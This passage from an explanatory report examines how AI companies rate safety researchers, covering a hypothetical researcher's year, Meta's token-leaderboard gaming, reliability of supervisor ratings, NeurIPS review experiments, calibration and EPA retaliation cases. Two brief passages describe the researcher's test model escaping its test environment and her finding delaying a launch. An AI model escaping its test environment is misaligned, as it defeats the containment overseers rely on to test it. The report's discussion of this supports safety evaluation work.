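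Meta rates staff twice a year and pays a bonus each time. It gives new equity once a year, based on the average of the two ratings. Under this cycle, Marsh's failed training method would have filled nearly the whole first period, and both of her useful findings would have come in the second. If she were rated "Needs Improvement" and then "Outstanding", with half of her target bonus at stake each time, she would receive $75,000 in bonuses, slightly more than a colleague rated "Excellent" twice. But she would have to keep her job after the first rating to earn the second bonus, and in 2025 Meta cut about 5 per cent of its workforce, aiming at low performers.

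The bonus for a given rating can also change from year to year. In 2023 Meta reduced its 85 per cent bonus multiplier for people who "meet most expectations", according to Fortune (2023).

Less is public about who decides the ratings. An undated guide to Facebook's earlier reviews, from the careers site Candor, describes self-assessments, peer reviews and a calibration stage before the final rating. It lists learning as one criterion, including what colleagues had learned from the employee. Marsh might have received some credit under that criterion for ruling out a bad method. It is unclear whether Checkpoint kept the criterion or the calibration stage.

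### AI use as a criterion at Meta

In November 2025 Meta's head of personnel, Janelle Gale, told staff that their "AI-driven impact" would count in reviews from 2026, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025). An employee then built a leaderboard that ranked colleagues by how many tokens they used, and heavy users could earn the title "Token Legend". Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, so the leaderboard measured how much people used the tools, not what they got done.

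Fortune (2026) reported that some employees left AI agents running for hours to increase their totals. In *The Pulse*, Gergely Orosz describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce who deliberately wasted tokens to reach usage figures they treated as targets. The employee took the leaderboard down in April 2026 after data from it leaked. Meta said it had not asked for this.

By September Meta had changed its guidance. *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wired report that reviews no longer use AI usage as a criterion and that results "can be supported by AI or other means". Gaming may not have been the only reason for the change, since Google had reportedly limited Meta's supply of tokens in June. According to Digital Trends' *Meta is changing how it judges employees after an unusual AI experiment*, Meta maintains that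 it always judged people on their contributions and never used adoption labels such as "AI Native" in evaluations.

In 2026, Google began counting AI use in some software engineers' performance reviews, according to the Hindustan Times article *Tech firms aren't just encouraging workers to use AI. They're enforcing It*. A safety researcher under such a rule would have a reason to let an agent read training records even when it would be better to read them herself.

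### OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI has not published a rating scale, a review calendar, a target distribution of ratings or any process for calibrating them. Its job advertisements link pay to individual performance but don't explain how the company measures performance. A profile on the jobs site Built In says OpenAI promotes people ad hoc, with no fixed annual cycle, but this is weak evidence because the profile cites no source.

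In December 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule that new staff must stay a year before any of their equity vests, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025). If a grant vests evenly over four years, a researcher who loses her job after 11 months now keeps about 23 per cent of it. Under the old rule she would have kept nothing, so a poor first rating could have cost her the whole grant.

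Anthropic sorts its staff into levels, but there is no public information about how it rates them within a level, how often, or who decides. Even less is public about xAI. In 2022 its founder, Elon Musk, asked employees of the social network X to explain what they had accomplished each week, but X was a different company at the time, so the request is little evidence of how xAI rates research.

Job advertisements are the closest thing to published standards for safety researchers at these companies. They list duties, but a manager could not tell from them whether a researcher who produced one excellent deception test and no papers had a good year or a mediocre one.

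### Expected shares in a small team

Meta expects about 10 per cent of staff to be rated below "Excellent", but it has not said whether it applies that share to each team or across larger groups. If it applies the share to each team, a manager of eight safety researchers would be under pressure to rate one of them below "Excellent", even if all eight were good. If it applies the share across several hundred people, the safety team may have nobody below "Excellent", but managers then have to compare an interpretability researcher with an engineer who builds advertising software.

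By the mid-2010s, several large companies, including Microsoft and General Electric, had moved away from ranking colleagues against each other. They wanted to encourage collaboration and stop penalising good people in outstanding groups. Yildirim (2026) notes in *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* that Google, Meta and Amazon have strengthened such comparisons since 2022.

Yildirim's paper is a mathematical study of when each approach motivates people better. Employees in the model work hard because they want to look talented, and their output is the sum of talent, effort and luck. A colleague's success can help an employee by suggesting that the company hired a talented group, or hurt them if the company uses it as a benchmark. The best confidential ratings compare colleagues when a person's output is a good guide to their talent, and reward each person for the team's success when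 luck matters more.

Luck matters a great deal in safety research, so the model supports rating safety researchers partly as a team. The model assumes that each employee has a separate task, whereas Marsh and the colleague who fixed the scoring error worked on the same one. But shared work probably strengthens the case for team ratings, because nobody can divide the credit for it.

### What managers can look at instead

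Without a published standard, a manager has to use substitutes. Beck recalls how engineers at Facebook learned to guide their work by whatever their reviews recorded. He came to hate the question "Is that OKR work?", meaning whether a task served the official objectives and key results.

Papers have the advantage that outsiders judge them. But counting papers rewards new results that a researcher can finish, write up and get permission to release, and much necessary work is not new. A researcher who spends three months checking whether last year's tests still work on this year's models helps the company, but few conferences would accept a paper on it.

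Rating researchers on their contribution to a model launch fits the emphasis on "impact" at Google and Meta. It rewards safeguards that reach users and assessments finished on time, but neglects research for models that don't exist yet. Marsh's warning in November counts against her if "contribution" means helping to get a model released, but it was her best work of the year if the term includes finding good reasons to wait.

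A manager can also ask whether other teams have adopted a researcher's safety tests. Teams use their own time and computing power to run a test, so they are unlikely to adopt a useless one unless ordered to. But product teams may prefer quick tests that their models usually pass. A slow test for a rare and serious danger could be more valuable even if no team wants to run it.

Rating researchers by the number of problems they find would suit Marsh, who found two important ones. It would reward people for looking hard, but it would also tempt them to report one fault as five, and it would favor whoever works on the worst-behaved model. A colleague who tests a model just as carefully and finds nothing has also produced evidence, but she would score zero. Weighting problems by severity would reduce the padding but would not change her score.

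Peers often know things that aren't recorded, such as whose hunch led to a discovery. At Meta, staff spent 330,000 hours on peer feedback in each cycle, but fewer than a quarter of managers found it helpful, according to a memo described by Mediaweek. Managers may find feedback unhelpful when it contradicts them, even if it is right. Peers also tend to favor people who are pleasant and helpful, and they can be hard on someone who has just delayed their launch.

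The remaining substitute is the manager's own view of a researcher's judgement, meaning whether she picks problems that matter, stops in time when an idea fails, and distrusts results that look too good. It is the only substitute that can give proper credit for a well-run project that fails. But it requires a manager who understands the research and has time to read it closely, and it favours researchers who share the manager's taste in problems. Beck warns that managers tend to see "good employees" as those who are easy to manage, make the manager look good and are simple to review.

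Marsh's year looks poor if her manager counts papers and very good if he counts the problems she found. A manager who is allowed to choose the criterion in January, after the work is done, can defend almost any rating.

### The argument for vague criteria

A company might still have good reasons to leave the criteria vague, though none of the five seems to have publicly defended doing so. The economic case is that fixed criteria encourage staff to neglect work the criteria leave out, as the multitask model predicts, whereas staff who don't know exactly what counts have to try to do good work in general.

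The token episode only partly supports this. Meta's official criterion, "AI-driven impact", was vague, but some employees still inflated their token counts, which the company said did not affect ratings. They could see the counts and guessed that the counts mattered. A vague criterion therefore does little to prevent gaming when employees can see a number they think may affect their ratings.

In 1994 the economists George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy examined when a company can rely on subjective judgement. In their model, employer and employee can both see what the work was worth, but neither could prove it in court. A bonus based on that worth corrects the distortion that countable measures cause. But the company can deny a deserved bonus, so the employee will work for it only if they believe the company will pay.

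Let b be the bonus, V the company's yearly profit while staff trust its judgement, and V₀ its yearly profit once they don't and it has to fall back on countable measures. Cheating saves b once and costs V − V₀ in every later year. At a discount rate r, that yearly loss is worth (V − V₀)/r today, so the company pays the bonus if

b ≤ (V − V₀)/r

Suppose a company has promised a researcher a $60,000 bonus for good judgement, and being trusted to keep such promises is worth $15,000 a year to the company. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, it would lose $150,000 by breaking the promise, so it pays the bonus. At 30 per cent it would lose only $50,000, so it keeps the money. A company that believes the next two years of competition will decide its future is closer to the second case, which makes its promises to reward good judgement less credible.

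Better countable measures can make a subjective bonus less credible, because they improve the company's position after it has lost its employees' trust, which raises V₀. In the example, if the value of trust falls to $5,000 a year, the company cheats even at 10 per cent. But Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show that where neither kind of measure works well alone, adding a countable one can make the subjective bonus credible.

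### The manager's discretion

The main weakness of this defence is that employer and employee often disagree about how good the work was. In W. Bentley MacLeod's 2003 model of this case, each side forms a private opinion of the work, so the employee cannot tell whether a low rating is honest. Low ratings save the company money, so it would always be tempted to give them. The risk of conflict restrains it, because an employee who feels cheated can hurt the company by quitting, complaining or refusing to cooperate.

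Because conflict is wasteful, the best contract in the model uses low ratings sparingly and makes pay more equal than it would be with a provable measure. When the two opinions are unrelated, everyone except those with the worst evaluation gets the same pay. When they agree closely, the contract can work nearly as well as one based on a provable measure. Meta's scale, on which about 90 per cent of staff get at least 115 per cent of their target bonus, resembles the model's best contract at the bottom but not at the top.

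Competent safety researchers disagree about which dangers matter and which methods are promising, so their situation is closer to MacLeod's model than to the earlier one. This is a reason not to tie large sums to one manager's opinion. Researchers at frontier AI companies can at least hurt their employer in a dispute by leaving, because rival companies want to hire them. But if ratings stay confidential, other researchers may never learn that a company treats people unfairly, so its reputation may not suffer. Yildirim finds that employers prefer confidential ratings and employees prefer public ones, but for a different reason: confidential ratings can provide stronger incentives.

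Google described its 2025 changes as budget-neutral. When the bonus budget is fixed, the company saves nothing by marking Marsh down, because the money goes to somebody else. Her manager could still mark her down out of annoyance about the delayed launch. She would also be competing for the same money with the colleagues whose help she needs.

A company can decide in advance which kinds of work count and leave open how well someone has to do them. Much of the disagreement over vague expectations comes from treating these as a single choice. Marsh's manager could have told her at the start of the year that finding a serious problem before a launch counts in full, even if it delays the launch, without setting a target for how many to find. She would have had no total to inflate, and he would have needed a better reason than the missed date to give her a low rating.

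## How reliable ratings are and how they can be checked

Marsh's manager could follow a fair rule carefully and still give a rating that another manager would not. Personnel psychologists have studied such disagreement for decades, mostly in ordinary jobs. Typically, two supervisors who know the same employees rate them separately, and researchers calculate how closely their ratings match. This measure, called interrater reliability, is 0 if the ratings are unrelated and 1 if the supervisors agree fully.

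### What the studies found

*Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) pooled earlier studies and gives the best-known estimate of the interrater reliability of supervisors' ratings of overall performance, 0.52. Colleagues who rated each other agreed less than supervisors did. Raters were also more consistent with themselves than with one another, so a manager can hold the same opinion of a researcher for years without any other manager sharing it.

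In *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings, the Best Estimate Is Still .52*, Shen, Cucina and colleagues (2014) defend the reliability estimate of 0.52, which is based on 40 samples and 14,650 employees. They list five other estimates, which range from 0.45 to 0.60.

Newer estimates are higher. In some of the older studies, one of the two raters was a more senior leader who didn't supervise the employee directly. *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings* (Speer, Delacruz and colleagues, 2023) included only samples in which both raters were direct supervisors. Just 22 samples qualified, and their average reliability was 0.65. The average was 0.67 for ratings collected for research and 0.60 for ratings from a company's normal operations, perhaps because managers are more candid when their ratings don't affect anyone's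 pay.

*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) also estimates reliability at 0.65, from 132 samples. Its weighting method keeps a few very large studies from dominating the result. That is sensible because a single study from 1990 supplied about two-thirds of the employees in the 1996 analysis. Reliability was 0.57 for managers and 0.68 for other staff, and the paper advises against using one average for all jobs.

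No frontier AI company appears to have published a reliability figure for ratings of its own researchers. Safety research resembles management in that results come late and are hard to observe, so a value between 0.5 and 0.6 is a reasonable guess, but only a guess.

### How much of a rating comes from the rater

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, tried to separate the employee's influence on ratings from the rater's. They used two datasets, covering 2,350 and 2,142 managers. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three aspects of performance, and the managers also rated themselves.

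With seven raters and three aspects of performance, researchers can estimate where differences in the scores come from. If all seven rate a person highly, that person probably performs well. If one boss gives high marks on everything and nobody else does, the marks probably reflect how that boss rates. If both bosses hold a view that the peers don't share, it probably comes from seeing the person as a supervisor does.

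The raters' personal tendencies accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in ratings in one data set and 53 per cent in the other. The performance of the person rated accounted for only 21 and 25 per cent. Random error accounted for 11 and 18 per cent, and the raters' position in the company explained little.

These ratings were meant to help managers develop, and they included self-ratings and ratings by subordinates. Performance may account for a larger share of a rating when a direct supervisor gives it to help decide pay. But the study's results make it hard to treat one rater's score as a measurement of the employee alone.

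*Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings*, which pools 115 samples with 37,752 people, reports a weak correlation of 0.22 between employees' ratings of themselves and their supervisors' ratings. Marsh and her manager could therefore start their January conversation with very different ratings of her work, even if both are honest.

### What follows from a reliability of 0.52

In classical test theory, reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between employees. The rest is error. The best estimate of someone's real standing therefore lies closer to the average than their rating does:

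expected distance from average = reliability × (rating − average rating)

If ratings have a reliability of 0.52, the expected true performance of someone rated one point below average is about half a point below average. This is the mean for everyone with that rating, and some of them will truly be a full point below or worse.

If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, there is a 27 per cent chance that a second, equally well-placed supervisor would rate the same person average or better.

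Disagreement between supervisors matters most at the bottom of the scale. Suppose two supervisors each pick the weakest 10 per cent of the same large group, about the share that Meta expects in its two lowest grades. If the reliability of their ratings is 0.52, only about a third of their picks would be the same, rising to about 43 per cent at 0.65. If a company dismisses people from these grades, who loses their job therefore depends partly on who their manager is.

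Averaging several independent ratings helps because individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average of n raters who each have reliability r:

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For two raters at 0.52, that is 1.04 / 1.52, or 0.68. The table gives results for up to four raters, based on the 1996 estimate and the two main figures from Speer and colleagues.

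| Number of independent raters | Starting at 0.52 | Starting at 0.60 | Starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Adding a second rater improves reliability more than adding any later one. If Marsh's average rating from four people were one point below the mean, her expected standing would be about 0.8 points below the mean, and the company would have much better grounds for acting on the rating.

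### The dispute over the meaning of 0.52

These calculations count any difference between two supervisors as error. Murphy and DeShon (2000) reject that assumption in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*. They argue that raters differ systematically and that these differences are not random noise. They prefer generalizability theory, which splits the variation in ratings by source, such as the employee and the rater, so that rater differences don't automatically count as measurement error.

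On their account, agreement between raters can understate or overstate how reliable the ratings are. One supervisor may have watched Marsh design her experiment while another saw how she handled the delayed launch, so their ratings could differ even though both are accurate. Or both supervisors may like her because she is good company, and agree for that reason, which is unrelated to her research.

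Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones replied that the proposal was radical and confused reliability with validity, which is whether a rating measures the right thing. *Progress in psychometrics*, Murphy and DeShon's answer, sets out the exchange. Shen and colleagues later added the practical argument that a company hires people for its own benefit, not one supervisor's, so it should care about what different supervisors would agree on.

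For pay and dismissal, Shen and colleagues have the better argument, though they were writing about hiring tests. If Marsh would have kept her job under another manager with the same facts, the outcome was partly luck, whatever statisticians call the difference. But Murphy and DeShon's point still matters when choosing a remedy. When two managers disagree because they saw different work, they should tell each other what they saw before anyone averages their ratings, because averaging alone would lose some of that information.

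### How well experts judge machine-learning research

Few of these studies concern research. More relevant evidence comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, whose organisers have twice had two separate committees judge the same papers.

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment when they chaired the conference in 2014, and described it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They randomly picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and divided the reviewers into two committees. Each of these papers had at least three reviewers from each committee. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 per cent.

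The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35 per cent. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The disagreement falls to 16 per cent after allowing for decisions that a committee had marked as borderline.

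The committees agreed least about the best papers. One picked 29 for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. This suggests that Meta may have trouble identifying who should get its triple bonuses. The committees also disagreed about which papers raised ethical concerns. One flagged 23 for an ethics review and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three.

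Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half the variation in NeurIPS reviewers' scores in 2014 was personal opinion that other reviewers did not share. The true share may be higher. If it were half, the average scores of three reviewers should correlate at about 0.75 between committees, by the Spearman-Brown formula, but the actual correlation was 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021.

Agreement between reviewers would matter less if their scores predicted which papers turned out to be useful. Cortes and Lawrence checked this by counting citations seven years later. Among the accepted papers, the correlation between quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they traced, it was a weak 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that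 reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

Citations are a flawed measure of value, and the reviewers were not asked to predict them with this score. Accepted papers also have a narrower range of scores, which lowers any correlation. Even so, a manager should be cautious about basing pay on small differences between good researchers.

The results also matter for reviews that count publications. Cortes and Lawrence warn that companies have begun to count papers at leading conferences in performance reviews, where luck matters more because each review covers a short period. Suppose many equally good researchers each submit two papers a year, and each paper has an even chance of acceptance. About a quarter of the researchers will have both papers accepted that year, and another quarter will have neither accepted.

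A manager has some advantages over a conference reviewer, because they can watch the work all year and ask questions about it. But conference reviewers judge finished papers without knowing who wrote them, and they have no launch date to meet. Marsh's manager has more reason to be biased, and also has to judge less tidy work, since much of it never became a paper.

### Written criteria

Besides fixing the criteria before the year begins, a company can have managers score each one separately. Cortes and Lawrence suggest this for conferences, where reviewers would score clarity, rigour, significance and originality, and the committee would decide how to combine the scores. Two reviewers who see the same strengths and weaknesses would then not reach different totals just because one cares more about originality.

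For Marsh, the separate scores might cover her choice of problem, the design of her experiments and what the company learned from them. She could then score well on design even though her training method failed. Her manager would have to explain a low score for a particular part of her work, and she could challenge that explanation more easily than a general impression.

Criteria can make ratings more consistent without making them more accurate. Cortes and Lawrence point out that a committee could be perfectly consistent by accepting papers according to how many references they contain, but its decisions would be inaccurate. They add that if errors are unavoidable, it may be better for them to vary, because otherwise the same kind of paper is rejected every time. If a company's written criteria ignored failed experiments, every manager would mark Marsh down for her spring, and transferring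 to another team would not help her.

### A second reader

The most direct check is a second, independent rating of the work. If the second rater is as reliable as the manager, combining the two ratings raises reliability from 0.52 to 0.68. The second rater should come from outside the manager's reporting line, so that the same executive cannot influence both ratings, and should write down a judgement before seeing the manager's. Parts of banking and aviation have gone further, with separate rating chains for some staff.

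Besides averaging out opinions, a second reader may notice something the first missed. In some of the NeurIPS disagreements, one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other overlooked. A second reader of Marsh's test records might find that a badly configured server had allowed her model to escape its test environment. They might also confirm that the danger was real, which would make it harder for a manager annoyed about the launch to call her warning exaggerated.

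A second reading takes several hours of a qualified person's time for each researcher, and confidential projects limit who can do it. An outsider also sees less of the daily work than a direct supervisor does, so expecting the full gain to 0.68 is optimistic. A company could concentrate second readings on the lowest and highest proposed ratings, where the most money and jobs are at stake.

### Calibration

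Calibration meetings already bring in other managers, which corrects some errors. *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* describes how committees lowered the ratings of generous supervisors and raised those of strict ones. This made ratings more consistent but also bunched them in the middle of the scale. HR Dive, reporting on a three-year study at a multinational company, notes that the reduced spread made high and low performers harder to identify. Calibration therefore helps a safety researcher whose manager is unusually harsh, but it may lower the rating of one who did outstanding work.

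Committees were also less likely to change the rating of an employee far below them in the hierarchy. They deferred to the supervisor, who knew more about the person. This is sensible if the supervisor is fair, but it gives the least protection to a junior researcher with a biased manager.

The committee also depends on the information supervisors give it. Bol, Braga De Aguiar and Lill studied 737 employees and 114 direct supervisors at one company and found evidence that supervisors were strategic about what they shared in calibration. Speer, Tenbrink and Schwendeman (2019) found in two field studies that calibration meetings differ a good deal between companies, although managers generally saw them as an attempt to improve the ratings.

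A further danger is that one loud opinion spreads through the room. Suppose two managers would rate Marsh separately with a reliability of 0.52 each, so that the average of their ratings has a reliability of 0.68. Then a product director complains about the delayed launch before anyone else speaks, and half of each manager's error now comes from the director. The total error in each manager's rating is still 0.48, but 0.24 of it is common to both and does not average out. The reliability of the average becomes

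0.52 / (0.52 + 0.24 + 0.24/2) = 0.59

When the two managers hear the director first, the correlation between their ratings rises from 0.52 to 0.76. The company might take this agreement as a sign that the meeting worked, although the average rating became less accurate. Adding more managers who had heard the director first could not raise the accuracy of the average above 0.68, which two independent managers would have reached. Managers can reduce this risk by submitting written ratings before the meeting and by letting those who have read the work speak first.

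### Appeals

Low ratings contain enough error that some appeals should succeed, but appealing to the person who gave the rating is unlikely to achieve much. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, two committees reviewed the same papers. Where they disagreed, the organisers later showed senior reviewers the other committee's comments. The reviewers stood by the original decision in 45 per cent of responses, called the paper borderline in 48 per cent, and said the other committee had been right in only 7 per cent. These percentages are uncertain because the responses covered fewer than half of the disputed papers.

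Replies from authors and discussion among reviewers did not bring the committees much closer to agreement either. The correlation between their average scores rose from 0.575 to 0.586. Some authors put more effort into answering the committee that liked their paper, which may have limited the increase.

An appeal therefore needs a new reviewer with the power to change the rating. If the reviewer lacks that power, as at GitLab, an employee who disputes a rating gets little more than an explanation. Appeals also correct only ratings that are too low, since nobody contests one that is too high. A researcher who needs her manager's support next year may not appeal at all.

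### Audits of rating patterns

An audit compares many ratings to find errors that nobody could see in a single rating. A company could check whether one manager consistently rates lower than others, or whether interpretability researchers receive lower ratings than people who work on product safeguards. It could use the same method to look for retaliation against staff who raised concerns.

Safety teams are often too small for an audit to compare ratings between groups reliably. At a company with 100 safety researchers, 20 of them in interpretability, managers might mark interpretability researchers down by half a standard deviation, which is a large penalty. The standard error of the difference between the groups is √(1/20 + 1/80), or 0.25 standard deviations, so an audit at the usual 5 per cent significance level would have only about an even chance of detecting the penalty. Finding no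 significant difference in one year is therefore weak evidence that the ratings are unbiased. Combining several years of ratings would help.

If an audit finds a gap between two groups' ratings, someone still has to find out why, because one group may have done better work. Reading a sample of files from both groups is slow, but a statistical test cannot replace it.

Companies could also revisit old ratings, as Cortes and Lawrence did with old papers. Three years later, it might be clear that a poorly rated project had become the basis of a standard test, or that a highly rated one had produced nothing useful. This would be too late to change the original bonus, but the company would learn which managers had judged well and which kinds of work it tended to undervalue.

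### AI-drafted reviews

Some managers now use AI tools to help write performance reviews. According to Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), managers at the bank JPMorgan Chase can use an internal chatbot for this, but company guidelines forbid them to let it assign scores or decide promotions. It is unclear how far other companies let such tools influence these judgements.

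A chatbot can turn a few notes into a fluent, complete review. Before chatbots, a thin review was a sign that the manager had not looked closely. Now a second reader or an appeal panel may find it harder to tell whether the manager looked closely.

Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Bloomberg Government that AI tools cannot judge whether feedback is fair or relevant. An AI tool summarising Marsh's peer feedback could include a complaint from the colleague whose launch she delayed as evidence that she works badly with others, while a good manager might discount it. Lauren Hicks, a lawyer who represents employers, warned that a tool can also learn bias from a company's past reviews and repeat it more consistently than people would.

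These warnings come from lawyers and advocates and don't measure how often AI-drafted reviews go wrong. AI could also help, for example by finding a useful result from August that the manager had forgotten by January. David Walton, another lawyer quoted in the article, recommends that managers write their own assessment first and use AI only to improve it.

AI drafts are particularly hard to check because they are consistent. If every manager uses the same model, its errors will appear in all their reviews, and averaging will not remove them. Calibration might even look more successful, because the drafts describe similar work in similar terms. At a frontier AI company, the drafting tool may well be the company's own model, so the kind of system whose faults Marsh is employed to find could help assess her year.

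## How raising a safety concern can affect a review

Marsh's warning in November can lower her rating in three ways. The work behind it takes time from tasks her company counts toward the rating. The argument that follows can turn colleagues against her and make their feedback worse. Her manager may also mark her down because she spoke up. Only the last is punishment, and the other two can happen at a company where everybody means well.

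### Lost time

Marsh repeated her trials to confirm that the model had really escaped, wrote up the evidence, answered the product team's questions and tested the safeguard when it arrived. Suppose this took six weeks of a 26-week review period in which she would otherwise have built eight automated tests, so she finished only about six tests. Her self-assessment would look weaker than that of a colleague who finished eight, and a manager who compared only totals would rate her lower.

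The time a researcher loses by raising a concern depends partly on how the product team responds. She may need only a few days if the team accepts her finding at once, but she has to run more trials and attend more meetings if the team disputes it. A concern about an important product will therefore tend to take more time away from her countable work than an equally good concern about a minor one.

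### Conflict with colleagues

Suppose four peers score Marsh's collaboration from 1 to 5. Three give her a 4. The fourth, who had promised customers the new model by December, gives her a 2, which lowers her average from 4 to 3.5. The fourth peer may be sincere, since working with Marsh in November was probably unpleasant. Marsh's manager then reads that she is slow to compromise, and in calibration he hears the same from the managers whose launch slipped.

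Some criticism of this kind is fair. A researcher can be right about a danger and still insult people, and an employer may reasonably object to the insults. But almost anyone who brings bad news can be criticized for their tone. It helps to ask whether the critic can name something Marsh did besides disagree.

### Punishment

A manager who wants to punish Marsh can do it through ordinary review decisions. He can choose peer reviewers who were on the delayed project, judge her year by papers after all, or say little in her defence at calibration. He is unlikely to write down his reason. Several people who lost their jobs at AI companies say their employers punished them for raising concerns, and the companies give other reasons.

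Suppose Marsh's review says she "struggled to bring work to a timely conclusion". Her manager might have written this because she built fewer tests, because a colleague complained, or because he was angry about the launch. Unless the company set a standard in advance for time spent on safety concerns, the criticism is hard to disprove. He may not know his own reason, because someone annoyed by a delay can honestly come to believe that the person who caused it works slowly.

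### Scientists at the Environmental Protection Agency

The best documented case outside AI concerns the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which assesses new chemicals before companies may sell them. In 2021 the non-profit Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility filed complaints on behalf of EPA scientists who said managers had punished them for disputing risk assessments. The agency's internal watchdog, the EPA Office of Inspector General, investigated five scientists' allegations and concluded that the agency had retaliated against three of them. It published a report on each scientist in September 2024, with the names and many of the ratings blacked out. Truthout's *EPA Scientists Pressured to Downplay Harms From Chemicals During Trump Admin* identifies the three as Martin Phillips, Sarah Gallagher and William Irwin.

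The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation* (2024) on Irwin describes the pressure on the scientists' division. The law gave the agency 90 days to decide on each new chemical. Until 2016, the division fully assessed about 20 per cent of them. Congress then required a full assessment of every one without extending the deadline, and the division got no extra staff. Managers testified that 90 days was not enough. A backlog of late cases grew, political appointees pressed managers to clear it, and one witness feared a worse performance evaluation if it did not shrink.

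When a manufacturer disputed an assessment, the division had to consider any new information the manufacturer sent in, so the case took longer. One witness testified that finding fewer hazards let assessors finish cases sooner. If assessors were rated on speed, they were rewarded for finding fewer hazards.

Assessors often had little or no test data on a new chemical, so they relied on data from a similar one, and choosing that chemical was partly a matter of judgement. In one dispute, Irwin concluded that a new chemical could harm reproduction, based on a study of a substance the body produces when it breaks the chemical down. He rejected a study of a similar chemical because the test subjects had received it in arachis oil. The oil belonged to the same chemical class, and Irwin thought it might occupy the enzymes that would otherwise break the chemical down, which would hide some of its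 toxicity. The deputy director of the office called his draft "disappointing". The manufacturer objected too, and the office's senior science adviser agreed to remove the warning about reproduction. The final assessment, in February 2021, used the study Irwin had rejected.

The office had no procedure for ending such disagreements. The deputy director and the science adviser edited the assessments, the assessors replied, and every round delayed the case. Neither official was in the assessors' chain of command, and no one ordered the assessors to make the changes. But the deputy director wrote in an email that not following her approach could be considered insubordination.

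### How the disagreements lowered ratings

Gallagher's supervisor did not oversee her daily work and had no background in human health, and therefore relied on what other managers said. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General, the supervisor heard only praise until about March 2020. Then pressure to clear the backlog grew, and the supervisor began to hear about constant "back and forth". Gallagher's conduct had also changed. The previous year, she had written down her disagreements and let the case move on, but now she kept arguing, which took time.

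Some of the managers were also hostile. During one dispute in 2020, managers and assessors met and adopted Gallagher's approach. Afterwards, the science adviser suggested letting her write up the assessment and "build the record" of her performance. The deputy director and the supervisor's boss asked the supervisor to find out whether the agency could demote her. The supervisor thought Gallagher was on the border between two ratings and gave her the lower one, partly because senior managers did not seem to support the higher one. The supervisor also claimed Gallagher had been late with work unrelated to the disagreements, but could not produce any record of this.

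All three causes therefore contributed to Gallagher's rating. She had spent more time on disputes, colleagues had complained about her, and at least two senior officials wanted her demoted. The supervisor who took these into account when rating her may not have wished her any harm.

Gallagher also missed out on an award. Managers ranked their staff as high, medium or low, and the office used the rankings to hand out cash awards of up to $5,000 or time off. Five of the 101 employees were eligible but got neither, and Gallagher was one of them, although she received $250 for other work. The office distributed cash awards in July 2020, three months before she received her written rating, so the rating cannot have been the reason she missed out. The inspector general's office found that the same hostility had affected both the rating and the award decision.

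Phillips's supervisor was even less certain about the reasons for a low rating. The supervisor told the EPA Office of Inspector General that the quality of Phillips's work had not declined but its timeliness had. Yet the supervisor had not counted late cases or checked whether scientific disagreements caused the delays. The supervisor agreed that delays caused by such disagreements should not affect a rating, and said that an explicit instruction to disregard disagreements might have changed the result.

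Irwin's overall rating stayed the same, but his grade for work on new chemicals fell by two levels. In the review comments, his supervisor cited only disagreements and delays. When Irwin complained of harassment in 2019, the supervisor had called him "unhinged" in an email. The inspector general's office therefore found that the lower grade broke the federal whistleblower law and the agency's scientific integrity policy. It also upheld Irwin's claim about his transfer out of new-chemicals work. A draft staffing plan of May 13, 2020 had kept him there, but the science adviser objected the next day, and the official in charge of the plan moved him.

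The managers rejected these conclusions. The supervisor who rated Phillips replied that the rating reflected overall performance, including on legal deadlines that were a priority in the agency's strategic plan, and that nobody is entitled to the same rating every year. The supervisor had also raised one of Phillips's grades after an objection. The agency published its guidance on scientific disagreements only in October 2020, after the review period had ended. The official who moved Irwin denied wanting to retaliate and said that, being new to the role, they had relied on the science adviser. These are reasonable points about the managers' intentions, but they don't solve the main problem with the ratings, which is that the supervisors could not show how much of the delay was unrelated to the disagreements.

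### Claims that failed

The five scientists alleged 28 acts of retaliation, and the investigators upheld five. The table adds up the claims in the five reports.

| Type of action | Claims | Upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating or critical review | 6 | 3 |
| Withheld award | 1 | 1 |
| Reassignment or changed duties | 5 | 1 |
| Lost post or promotion | 7 | 0 |
| Refused leave or compensatory time | 2 | 0 |
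| Harassment | 5 | 0 |
| Blacked out in the public version | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **28** | **5** |

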